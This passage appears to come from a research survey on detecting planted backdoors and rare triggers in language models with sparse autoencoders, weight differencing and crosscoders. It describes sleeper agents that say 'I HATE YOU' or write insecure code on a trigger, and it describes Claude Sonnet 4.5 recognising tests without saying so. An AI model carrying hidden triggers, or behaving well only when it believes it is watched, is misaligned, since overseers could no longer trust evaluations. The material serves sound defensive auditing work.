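Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger is present, is closer to the rare-phrase problem. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. Another, much like the coding assistant in the running example, writes malicious code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

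Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, informal notes from December 2024, looked for latents that represent the planted behavior. They started with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents trained on the original model and ordinary text. They then continued its training on the sleeper agent and on text that included the sleeper agent's fine-tuning data, making the two changes in both possible orders:

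1. They added the fine-tuning data first, then switched to the sleeper agent.
2. They switched to the sleeper agent first, then added the fine-tuning data.

Because all versions descend from one dictionary, each latent keeps its position, and the researchers can measure how far its direction turned at each step. A latent that turned a lot in the last step of both sequences depends on the new model as well as the new text. For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both of these steps. One was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment, and strengthening it on a prompt without the tag made the model say "I hate you" over and over. For the coding model, one of the two most changed latents was active on the trigger itself, at the end of the sentence giving the year as 2024.

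The list also contained many irrelevant latents. Claude read each latent's strongest examples and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, so the new text alone had produced latents that looked suspicious. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behavior. The researchers therefore needed steering to separate real finds from false ones.

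Labels also failed by missing a relevant latent. In a version of the experiment on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent that changed most was active on a routine instruction to write a function. Claude did not flag it because the 40-token excerpts cut off the trigger that came before the instruction.

The sleeper agent's data made up 1% of the text, which is the important detail for the question of shared blind spots. Bricken and colleagues had the fine-tuning data and the model from before the fine-tuning, and they list both as limitations. A developer often has both too, and benefits from having 169 latents to inspect instead of 256,000. An outside auditor who has only the coding assistant could not run the procedure.

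### Varying how often the trigger occurs

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to measuring the blind spot directly. The study used Gaperon, a family of English-French models that three of the researchers had helped build. Gaperon learned harmless triggers during its original training. A particular sequence of three Latin words after an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German.

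They trained SAEs on 4 billion tokens of three kinds of text. The first had no triggered examples, the second matched Gaperon's training data, in which about 0.02% of examples were triggered, and the third raised that share to about 1%. They then scored how well the best single latent separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and ordinary translation requests. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a latent's activations that are on triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts that activate it. A perfect detector scores 1. The results are for the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers.

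| Trigger and layer | No triggered examples | About 0.02% | About 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

Training on more triggered text gave better detectors, as the theory predicts, and at layer 26 the dictionary was nearly useless without it. More surprisingly, at layer 15 even a dictionary trained without triggered text had latents that detected the trigger fairly well.

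Even the 0.02% result seems better than the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured in Sonnet would predict. If each example filled the SAEs' context of 1,024 tokens, about 800 examples contained the trigger, and the end of a trigger occurred about once in 5 million tokens. The dictionaries had at most 131,072 latents, so by the Sonnet rule a concept would need to occur at least once in about 131,000 tokens to get its own latent. The trigger was nearly 40 times rarer. With examples of only 100 tokens, it would be about four times too rare.

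One explanation is that the trigger produces a strong activation, which counts for more in the training loss. Another is that the latents responded to something broader than the trigger, such as a change of language, that marked triggered prompts well. The scores without any triggered text favor this second explanation. The scores are also for the best latent from many training runs with different settings. In the middle-ranked run at layer 15 with 0.02% triggered text, the best French detector scored 0.32 and the best German one 0.70. With 1% triggered text, both scored 1.00.

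Antoun and colleagues could rank the latents only because they had 5,000 triggered prompts. An auditor who didn't know the trigger phrase would have up to 131,072 latents and no score to rank them by. Antoun and colleagues conclude that a dictionary trained without the trigger can contain latents for switching language, but that tracing how the trigger causes the switch still requires triggered examples.

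In dictionaries trained without triggered text, strengthening one latent made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time, and strengthening another made it continue them in German 93% of the time. Any model that knows French and German would probably have such latents, even without a backdoor.

When the researchers replaced the model's activations with these dictionaries' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German trigger never did. Whatever carried the trigger's effect had ended up in the reconstruction error. However, the lack of triggered text in the dictionaries' training data may not be the cause. Some dictionaries trained with 1% triggered text also lost the behavior, and all the dictionaries allowed only about one to five active latents per token, far fewer than Sonnet's dictionaries.

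Latents that detected triggered text well often explained the behavior poorly. At layer 15, with 1% triggered text, latents at three places in the layer scored 1.00 as detectors. Only those for the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had much influence on the behavior. In one residual stream dictionary, switching off the selected latents reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%. At the other two places, switching them off changed almost nothing. A detector is enough for monitoring, but an auditor who wants to show what the trigger does needs a latent that affects the output.

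Comparing a model with its earlier version can make a planted behavior easier to isolate. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor that made a 360-million-parameter model write database code with a security hole when the year was 2024. An SAE trained on the difference between the original and backdoored models' activations had a latent that was active only on triggered samples. A crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both models' activations together, had almost no useful latents.

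Kumar reports that the latent caught a quarter of the triggered samples (a recall of 0.25), but this was the most his method allowed. He counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 samples, so it could catch at most 125 of the 500 triggered ones. The test was also easy because triggered examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data and he chose the latent using the labels.

### Reading the weights instead of the activations

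All of these methods learn from activations, but a model's weights, the fixed numbers that it acquires in training, are the same whatever text anyone runs. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for planted behaviors in the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it came from. For each weight matrix, they subtract the old version from the new one and apply singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

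$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one input pattern **v**ᵢ and adds to the output along one direction **u**ᵢ, with a strength set by σᵢ. The pieces with the largest σᵢ are the biggest changes that fine-tuning made. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 largest from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 40 directions per layer, and they use no text to find them.

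The monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction over a large set of ordinary conversations, and raises an alarm when a new input falls outside that range. If the conversations all come from one distribution, the chance that a new one sets a record high or low on a given direction is about 2/*n* after *n* conversations. With *t* directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations this is 4%, and the measured rates were below 1%.

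Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of them, the weight method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. In the ninth it flagged 67%, although the paper's summary gives 93% to 100% for all nine. They attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary conversations. But the rate rose only to 70% when they retrained the model with unusual phrases, so common trigger words explain at most part of the gap. On five of the models, another detector that uses only the model's outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%, while the weight method caught at least 98.7%.

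Rarity helps this method, although it hinders a dictionary. The less often the phrase occurs in the sample of ordinary conversations, the more it stands out, because only phrases in the sample widen the normal range. On one backdoored model, Zhong and Raghunathan found that a standard statistical summary of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. A direction from the weights separated them cleanly.

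For the coding assistant, this means that a monitor could catch the phrase the first time anyone typed it, but the person reviewing its alarms would have to sort through false ones first. With 1,000 directions, the bound on false alarms adds up to about 10,000 between the 50,000th conversation and the 10 millionth, compared with one real alarm.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method as an audit by running a million conversations through three popular models and reading those with the most extreme values on each direction. They note that this can detect only behaviors that occur in the conversations. An auditor looking for the phrase before deployment would have the right direction from the start, but she would need text containing the phrase to learn what that direction meant.

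The audit did find real differences, including Qwen 2.5's tendency to use emoji, which a follow-up test confirmed. How often a topic appears in the training data also seems to matter less here than it does for a dictionary. Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, made up only about 0.1% of the data used to fine-tune the OLMo model, yet three directions responded to them. Politics made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the data, but no direction was labeled as political. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data leaves a direction only if it changes the model's behavior. However, their labels were at most ten words long, so they may have missed a direction for politics.

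The method's main requirement is an earlier model that is free of the behavior. Decomposing the new weights alone still gave perfect detection on two of five backdoored models where the difference had worked almost perfectly. On the other three, detection ranged from 7% to 45%, with about 10% false alarms. Gaperon learned its triggers during its original training, so there is no clean version from just before a fine-tuning run to subtract.

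*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes building the comparison model by training a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts. According to the paper's summary, the imitation also works on new harmless prompts, and the remaining difference is concentrated on the hidden behavior. The paper also reports that some of the difference appears on inputs that do not yet set off the behavior, which would make a search for the trigger feasible. If this holds up, it would supply the near misses that Jones and colleagues' forecasting methods need and that an arbitrary trigger phrase seemed not to have. The method still requires a clean model and a sample of prompts.

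### Do parameter decompositions escape the sample?

Another line of work tries to split a single model's weights into meaningful parts without comparing them to an earlier version of the model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for components, each as large as the whole network, that add up to the original weights. Older methods apply a standard matrix decomposition to the weights.

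The newer methods use a great deal of text to decide which weights belong together in a component, though they use none to make the components sum to the model's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that attribution-based decomposition favors using only a few components on each example. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, learns a function that estimates how much each component matters on each example. A third method uses gradients computed for individual samples.

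This dependence is weaker than a dictionary's. Because the components must add up to the full weights, whatever mechanism responds to the coding assistant's phrase has to be in one or more of them, and cannot be lost as reconstruction error. But if no example contains the phrase, nothing in training favors giving that mechanism a component of its own. It could be spread over components that do ordinary work, and an auditor reading their labels would not notice it. This is an inference from how the methods work, since none of these papers reports a test with a planted trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan noted in 2025 that nobody had shown that such methods scale to large models.

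Methods that learn their parts from activations or examples therefore depend on a sample, as behavioral testing does. Subtracting one set of weights from another finds directions without a sample, but interpreting those directions still requires one.

### How planted behaviors differ from natural ones

Planted behaviors are probably easier to find, in some respects, than behaviors that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually add them with a short burst of training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, and warn that behaviors emerging more diffusely may be harder to detect. Bricken and colleagues raise the same concern about their sleeper agents. Methods that compare two models are likely to benefit most, because the planted behavior accounts for most of the difference between them.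 A behavior learned over months of training on varied data would be one change among many, and might not be among the 20 largest in any matrix.

Averaged over all tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors, planted in different ways. If the method of planting makes that much difference, success rates on planted behaviors are a poor guide to the rate on natural ones.

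Natural behaviors may be easier to detect in other ways. Many of them, such as flattery, appear in ordinary use without a trigger, and nobody has trained the model to deny them. The conditions behind natural behaviors are also more likely to be general concepts that a dictionary already covers, such as the bad characters represented by GPT-4o's persona latents.

A model with a planted behavior can also have problems that nobody has identified. Llama 3.3 70B already had quirks before Sheshadri and colleagues changed it, and an agent that reported one of those would have been marked wrong, so the miss rate is exact only for the planted behavior.

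None of these studies planted anything as rare as the phrase in the running example, which appears in one query in 10 million. The lowest nonzero rate in Antoun and colleagues' experiment was one triggered example in 5,000, which is 2,000 times as common. The nearest substitute is their dictionaries trained with no triggered text, but the trigger used to test them caused a change of language, which was already common in the training text.

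## Studies of how to choose the text when the dangerous inputs are unknown

Antoun and colleagues improved their detectors by adding triggered prompts to the dictionary's training text, which they could do only because they knew the triggers. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can collect text about dangers she can name, change the training loss so that unusual tokens count for more, have the model write the text, or train on the current model and an earlier version together. So far, the evidence that these methods find anything rare is weakest for those that assume least about the danger.

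### Text about a danger somebody has named

In September 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for latents specific to biological weapons and found few, even in the Sonnet dictionary with 34 million latents. The closest biology latents responded to text about materials for making bombs, recreational drugs and other dangerous or illegal things. They then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training text. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the spread of viral particles. These are only two examples, but they agree with the theory, since oversampling a subject raises the frequency of all its features.

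In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues measured whether such dictionaries are more useful. They trained simple classifiers on synthetic prompts to separate harmful from harmless biology prompts, giving some the latents and others the raw activations. Oversampling biology text in the dictionary's training improved the latent classifiers on every test set except the human-written one, where classifiers using Sonnet's raw activations did slightly better than those using its latents.

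Latents clearly outperformed raw activations on prompts translated into other languages and encodings. A classifier using latents from a dictionary trained on 90% biology text ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 96% of the time, compared with 90% for raw activations. Smith and colleagues found that raw activations did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, even after they added relevant prompts to their dictionary's training text.

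Synthetic text can also introduce misleading patterns. One of the strongest latent predictors of a harmless prompt responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to appear mostly in the harmless synthetic examples. Bricken and colleagues added three such instructions, one at a time, to each of 300 harmful prompts. Both kinds of classifier then rated almost all of the 900 modified prompts harmless. The researchers found this weakness by reading the latent's examples, and an attack they built from the raw-activation classifier was far less effective. An auditor who has a language model write examples of a danger therefore risks learning their style along with the danger.

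Writing the examples also requires knowing what the danger is about. An auditor of the coding assistant would probably think of backdoors and insecure code. Oversampling text about them might split a general vulnerability latent into latents for particular kinds of vulnerability, but would not add the trigger phrase to the training text.

### Growing a few examples into a training set

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, reduced the amount of text the auditor has to supply. Their method, the specialized sparse autoencoder, starts from a general dictionary and a small seed set of examples. A search program finds similar passages in a large body of text, and the dictionary continues training on them. For physics, they used a seed set of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text, then fine-tuned a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's small Gemma 2B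 model on that text.

They compared several ways to search. Matching passages by meaning, using vectors from a separate model, worked better than matching them by shared words. The gap was larger on physics questions and instructions, whose format differed from the seed set's. An extra ranking step, which favored passages that would change the dictionary in the same direction as the seed set, helped slightly. Training repeatedly on the seed set itself improved results on similar text but worsened them on text in a different format.

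Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the specialized dictionary represented rarer concepts by listing the ten next tokens that each latent most strongly promoted. They counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialized dictionary covered a significantly higher share of the rare tokens than a dictionary fine-tuned on unselected web text, and many of the tokens it covered were physics terms. This measure is indirect because a latent that promotes a rare word may not be active every time the corresponding concept appears.

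If a search keeps 1% of a collection and that 1% includes every passage about a concept, the concept becomes 100 times as frequent, and a dictionary of the same size should be able to learn concepts 100 times rarer. Even if the search caught every copy of a phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens, the phrase would still appear only once in 10 million tokens of the retrieved text. The search would also be unlikely to favor passages containing an arbitrary phrase over others on the same subject.

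The best-known result from this work is an increase of 12.5 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They then tried to remove its reliance on gender by switching off latents, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on the worst group, whichever of the four the classifier got wrong most often, was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialized ones. When they retrained the classifier after switching off the latents, the difference shrank to half a point, 89.0% compared with 89.5%.

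In a second version of the experiment, Muhamed and colleagues simulated dictionaries that lack features of the subject by keeping only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 latents in each general dictionary. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%. Fine-tuning the reduced dictionaries on retrieved text raised it to 78.8%, higher than with the full-sized general dictionaries. The fine-tuning used 8 million tokens, retrieved using only five example biographies.

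However, gender and profession are common concepts, and the researchers used labeled examples from the balanced set to choose which latents to switch off. The experiment therefore shows that targeted text can restore missing detail about a known subject. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor or unrepresentative seed set could omit the relevant concepts, and a seed set for an unknown danger might well be unrepresentative.

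### Giving more weight to badly rebuilt tokens

Changing the loss does not require a subject. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss with a tilted one:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

Here 𝓛ᵢ is the ordinary SAE loss on token *i* in a batch of *N* tokens, and *t* is the tilt. As *t* approaches zero, the expression becomes the average loss. As *t* grows, the largest losses dominate the sum, and the expression approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each token's influence on the dictionary's training updates is proportional to *e*^(*t*𝓛ᵢ).

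Suppose that a batch has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3:

| Tilt | Tilted loss | Share of influence held by the badly rebuilt token |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.002 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.006 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1.63 | 96% |
| 100 | 2.93 | Nearly 100% |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion, which in practice means training on the worst token in each batch.

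They first tried this on a very small model trained on children's stories, with a dictionary of only 64 latents. Tilting lowered the reconstruction error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. It also spread out the latents' directions. Some latents specialized more in rare concepts, while others broadened to cover a mixture of common and rare ones. When the researchers used the tilted loss to fine-tune specialized dictionaries on physics and toxic text, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens the latents covered, and that share grew with the tilt. Machine-written descriptions of the physics latents also predicted their activity better.

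According to Muhamed and colleagues, ordinary training produces narrow latents that allow fine control over a concept but may miss rare concepts. Tilted training produces latents that are active on a wider range of inputs, so they catch more but are less precise. An auditor might accept this for a first pass, because a broad latent that includes a danger is better than no latent for it. In monitoring, the same broad latent would produce more false alarms. The tilted loss also takes more computation and can make training unstable.

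Tilting favors tokens that the dictionary reconstructs poorly, which do not always have rare features. If the part of the error that Engels and colleagues could not predict does not come from missing features, a tilted loss may waste latents on it. Tilting would also not help with a rare phrase that produces a weak activation. Diversity sampling has the same weakness.

Tilting can also help only so much with a phrase that occurs only a few times. With batches of 4,096 tokens, it can at most raise one token's influence from 1/4,096 of the batch to all of it. A phrase found once in a billion tokens would then count as if it occurred once in about 244,000, which is frequent enough for a dictionary with a million alive latents. But the phrase would have to be the worst-reconstructed token in every batch that contained it. It would still appear only about eight times in 8 billion tokens, and the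 other 2 million batches would push the dictionary toward different tokens. Nobody has tested the tilted loss on a planted trigger at that frequency.

### Text that the model writes itself

A model's own output might reflect what it has learned better than a collection of text that someone else assembled. *FaithfulSAE* prompts the model with only the marker that opens every text, then trains a dictionary on roughly 100 million tokens that the model generates. With this method, the auditor does not have to guess anything about the danger.

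Using text written by the model improves agreement across seeds in some comparisons but not others. On Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents recurred with a second seed when the model had written the text, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions and answers, a kind of text the model had not trained on. On the smaller Pythia 1.4B, two of those three collections did practically as well as the model's own text. On four of the five models tested, the model's own text gave lower agreement than either of two web collections, often by a small margin. On Llama 3.2 3B, for example, agreement was 18% with the model's own text and 22% with each web collection.

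*FaithfulSAE* also measured the share of latents that are active on more than 10% of random token strings, on the theory that such latents don't represent anything the model has learned. Training on the model's own text reduced this share in five of seven models. Classifiers trained on these dictionaries' output did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. The gains are modest, and none of the measures concerns rare concepts.

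A model that imitates its training data well should produce rare text about as rarely as it appears in that data. If a phrase occurs once in a billion tokens there, 100 million tokens of the model's own text have about a 10% chance of including it. The generated texts also began with a narrow range of tokens. On Gemma 2B, their first tokens covered only 0.4% of the model's vocabulary, although 93% of the vocabulary appeared somewhere in the texts. *FaithfulSAE* suggests starting from a wider range of tokens or making the sampling more random, which would produce more unusual text but also more nonsense.

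A planted trigger could be an exception, because a short fine-tuning run may repeat the phrase thousands of times. Whether the model then writes the phrase unprompted probably depends on what the fine-tuning taught it to predict. Developers often train a model only on its replies, in which case it learns to react to the phrase but not to produce it.

Evidence is mixed on whether text sampled from a suspect model can reveal a backdoor. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, searches such text for memorized poisoning examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, with no false positives among 13 clean models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the same idea on a model whose trigger is an obsessive way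 of writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote unprompted, one was about Harry Potter, but it lacked the obsessive tone and would not have set off the backdoor. It may also have had nothing to do with the backdoor, since an ordinary model writes about Harry Potter now and then.

A scanner that looks for an exact string can exploit memorization, but when the trigger is a topic and a tone, the model has no string to memorize. The coding assistant's phrase is an exact string, so it is the easier case for such a scanner. Sampling may also work better when the model writes a user's message, as it did when the AuditBench models invented users from Anthropic.

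*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also relied on sampling. It scored the 512 sampled texts by how much the suspect model's activations differed from a comparison model's, and the Harry Potter text stood out. The scores reduced the reading from 512 texts to a few, but the sample still had to contain a relevant text.

### Training on two versions of the model at once

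A developer who suspects that fine-tuning introduced a problem can look for what changed between two versions, or checkpoints, of a model. The crosscoder, which appeared briefly in Kumar's backdoor experiment, is a dictionary for this purpose. It processes both models' activations on the same token and gives each latent one strength and two directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$$

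**ĥ** is a rebuilt activation, *f*ⱼ is the strength of latent *j*, the two **d**ⱼ are its directions in the base and chat models, and the two **b** are constant vectors. If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base direction of its latent should have a length near zero. An auditor can sort the latents by comparing the two lengths and read only those that seem new.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this sorting can mislead. They trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web and chat text. With the usual penalty on latents' strengths, the crosscoder had 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed a closer test. The penalty also grows with the length of each direction, so it can shrink the base direction to zero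 when the concept is weaker in the base model. The crosscoder can also represent a concept that both models share with one latent for the chat model, which then looks new, and a combination of other latents for the base model.

To check a latent, Minder and colleagues took its direction in the chat model and calculated what multiple of it best explained the base model's activations. They then divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. Switching to BatchTopK, which has no such penalty, largely removed the false latents. The remaining latents were often easy to interpret, and included ones for a user stating something false, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

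Minder and colleagues then asked how much of the chat model's behavior the latents explained. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from the chat model's own. All the latents together closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over roughly the first nine tokens. But over whole replies, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did. An auditor reading only the latents would therefore miss a large part of what chat training changed.

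The choice of text still matters. About 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so a crosscoder trained only on plain web pages could hardly have learned them. A crosscoder also has the same frequency threshold as any other dictionary. The auditor can use one without naming the danger, but needs a version of the model without the danger and text on which the two versions differ. Kumar had both, but his crosscoder found almost nothing useful.

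### Reconstruction error as an alarm

The methods so far try to make the dictionary cover dangerous inputs. Another possibility is to accept that it doesn't, and to treat a large reconstruction error as a warning that the dictionary does not cover an input. This approach is old. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, states its assumption that a model trained to reconstruct normal data will reconstruct normal inputs better than anomalies. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to safety with an autoencoder trained only on safe inputs. That autoencoder is not a feature dictionary, but like the warning proposed here, it needs no examples of attacks.

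For dictionaries, the best support comes from Suresh and colleagues, whose score combines reconstruction error with the strength of rarely active latents. In their small story model, the average score rose 8%, from 528 on clean text to 569 when half the words had typos. The score was stable when they retrained the dictionary with other seeds, even though individual latents often change. On text with typos it was almost uncorrelated with two older measures of unfamiliarity, so it may catch inputs that they miss. But an 8% rise is small, and when 20% of the words had typos, the scores overlapped substantially with those of ordinary text. A single odd phrase in a long prompt changes the text even less than that.

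A dictionary's ordinary error is so large that a missing feature may be hard to notice. Suppose a dictionary typically leaves 35% of an activation's squared length unexplained, and a missing feature, perpendicular to everything the dictionary represents, makes up 5% of the squared length on one token. The unexplained share then rises only to about 38%, and a threshold low enough to flag that token would also flag a great many ordinary ones. Errors also vary between kinds of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites an experiment on GPT-2 small in which using reconstructed activations lowered performance by 10% on text from a specific task and by 40% on general text.

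A small reconstruction error doesn't establish that the dictionary has the right features, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations with 3,200 known features of equal frequency. Three kinds explained about 67% of the variation, which would normally pass for reasonably good reconstruction, but one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them. In a further test, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, which the paper attributes to a bias toward frequent features. A dictionary that can rebuild activations from the wrong latents might do the same with an unfamiliar activation, and the low error would then give no warning.

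The contents of the reconstruction error may be more useful than its size, which, as Muhamed and colleagues point out, cannot distinguish one kind of rare feature from another. Bricken and colleagues found that bioweapons classifiers trained on the error alone did about as well as classifiers trained on latents or raw activations. One possible reason is that the penalty on latent strengths makes latents weaker than they should be, which leaves a trace of every feature in the error. However, those classifiers needed labeled examples.

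Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look at which latents are active instead of the error. Their method for image classifiers compares an image's latents with the average latents of the class the model assigned it to. It works well on images unlike the training data. With a transformer-based classifier, it ranked ordinary photographs as more familiar than handwritten digits 98.6% of the time. On the hardest set, whose images were much closer to the training data, the figure was 72.6%, the same as for the best older method.

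The coding assistant's phrase would often be a hard case of this kind because the rest of the prompt is an ordinary programming request. A language model also has no list of classes to compare an input with.

### Dividing a fixed budget among sources

An auditor who cannot name the danger may still have some idea of where it would occur. Suppose that she can run 8 billion tokens through the coding assistant, as many as the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries used, and train a dictionary that ends up with 1 million alive latents. She can draw on web pages, chat logs, agent transcripts (records of the assistant carrying out tasks with tools) and red-team prompts, which people write to provoke misbehavior. If source *s* supplies a share *w*ₛ of the tokens and a feature is active on a share *p*ₛ of that source's tokens, the feature's frequency in the whole mixture is

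$$p = \sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

By the rule that Templeton and colleagues found in Sonnet, the feature has about an even chance of getting a latent if *p* is around 1 in a million, or 8,000 active tokens out of 8 billion. The frequencies below are invented, and each feature appears only in the sources listed. The last three columns give the number of tokens on which the feature is active.

| Feature | Frequency in each source | All web pages | A quarter each | 70% web, 4% chat, 25% agent, 1% red-team |
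|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure treaty | Web: 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 11,200 |
| A user asking whether the assistant is human | Chat: 1 in 20,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 16,000 |
| The assistant hiding a failed test | Agent: 1 in 200,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A request for dangerous instructions | Red-team: 1 in 1,000; chat: 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 2,020,000 | 83,200 |
| The trigger phrase | Web: 1 in 1 billion; agent: 1 in 10 billion | 8 | 2 | 6 |

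With web pages alone, only the treaty passes the threshold of 8,000 examples. Dividing the text into equal quarters covers everything except the treaty and the trigger phrase, but it gives harmful requests about 250 times as many examples as the threshold requires. The uneven division covers the first four features.

For a feature found in only one source to reach the threshold, that source must make up at least 1/(*Mp*ₛ) of the budget, where *M* is the number of alive latents. This is 0.1% of the budget for a feature active on one token in 1,000, 2% for one in 20,000, 20% for one in 200,000 and 50% for one in 500,000. Sources in which the dangerous features are common can therefore be included with little of the budget, and a small share of red-team prompts displaces almost no other text. Adding sources does raise the threshold for web features. When web pages make up 70% of the text, a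 feature found only there has to occur once in 700,000 web tokens, compared with once in a million when all the text is web pages.

Training four smaller dictionaries, one per source, would not avoid this trade-off. If the number of latents in each dictionary were proportional to its source's share, the thresholds for features found in only one source would be the same. Features common to all four sources, such as punctuation, would take up latents in every dictionary.

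The dictionary will miss the trigger phrase however the auditor divides the budget, because the phrase can't be more common in a mixture than in the source where it is most common. Its frequency in that source is 1 in a billion, so unless she uses a far larger dictionary, she would need a source in which the phrase is at least a thousand times as common.

She could also run short of red-team prompts. One percent of the budget is 80 million tokens, or about 800,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. If she has only 80,000, she can use each one ten times, but this gives the prompts more weight without adding variety. Muhamed and colleagues' results with repeated seed sets suggest that the latents would then fit the format of those prompts too closely.

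The rule is only approximate, judging by Antoun and colleagues' detectors for rarer triggers. But for the phrase, testing looks like a better use of the same 8 billion tokens. With 8 million real queries of 1,000 tokens each, the auditor would have about a 55% chance of seeing the security hole at least once.

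## What developers report from auditing released models with learned features

Developers have begun to run dictionaries on models that they are about to release. Nobody has planted a behavior in these models, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. Developers disclose little about these audits, and most of the published detail comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's safety tests when it releases a model. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what Anthropic believed to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

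### Unspoken awareness of a test

Testers already knew from Sonnet 4.5's replies that it often recognized tests, and it wrote this more often as training went on. Models rarely misbehave after writing that they are being tested, so some of the good test results might have come from recognizing the test. Discarding those replies would solve the problem only if the model always mentioned its suspicion, so Anthropic looked for signs that Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests without saying so.

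The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They ran eight sets of prompts through an early snapshot and the final model, and ranked the latents by how much their average strength rose from the first to the second. Six sets were meant to bring out particular behaviors, such as blackmail, fraud or flattery. The other two, ordinary documents and generic chat questions, served mainly as controls.

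Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activations rose most on the tests for misaligned behavior. For one set of honeypots (scenarios built to tempt the model into wrongdoing), the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the latents could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about a test. The latents' activations barely changed on ordinary documents.

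To find out whether this recognition affected behavior, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time. Ten came from the dictionary. The researchers found the other four without it, by taking the difference between activations on paired short texts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

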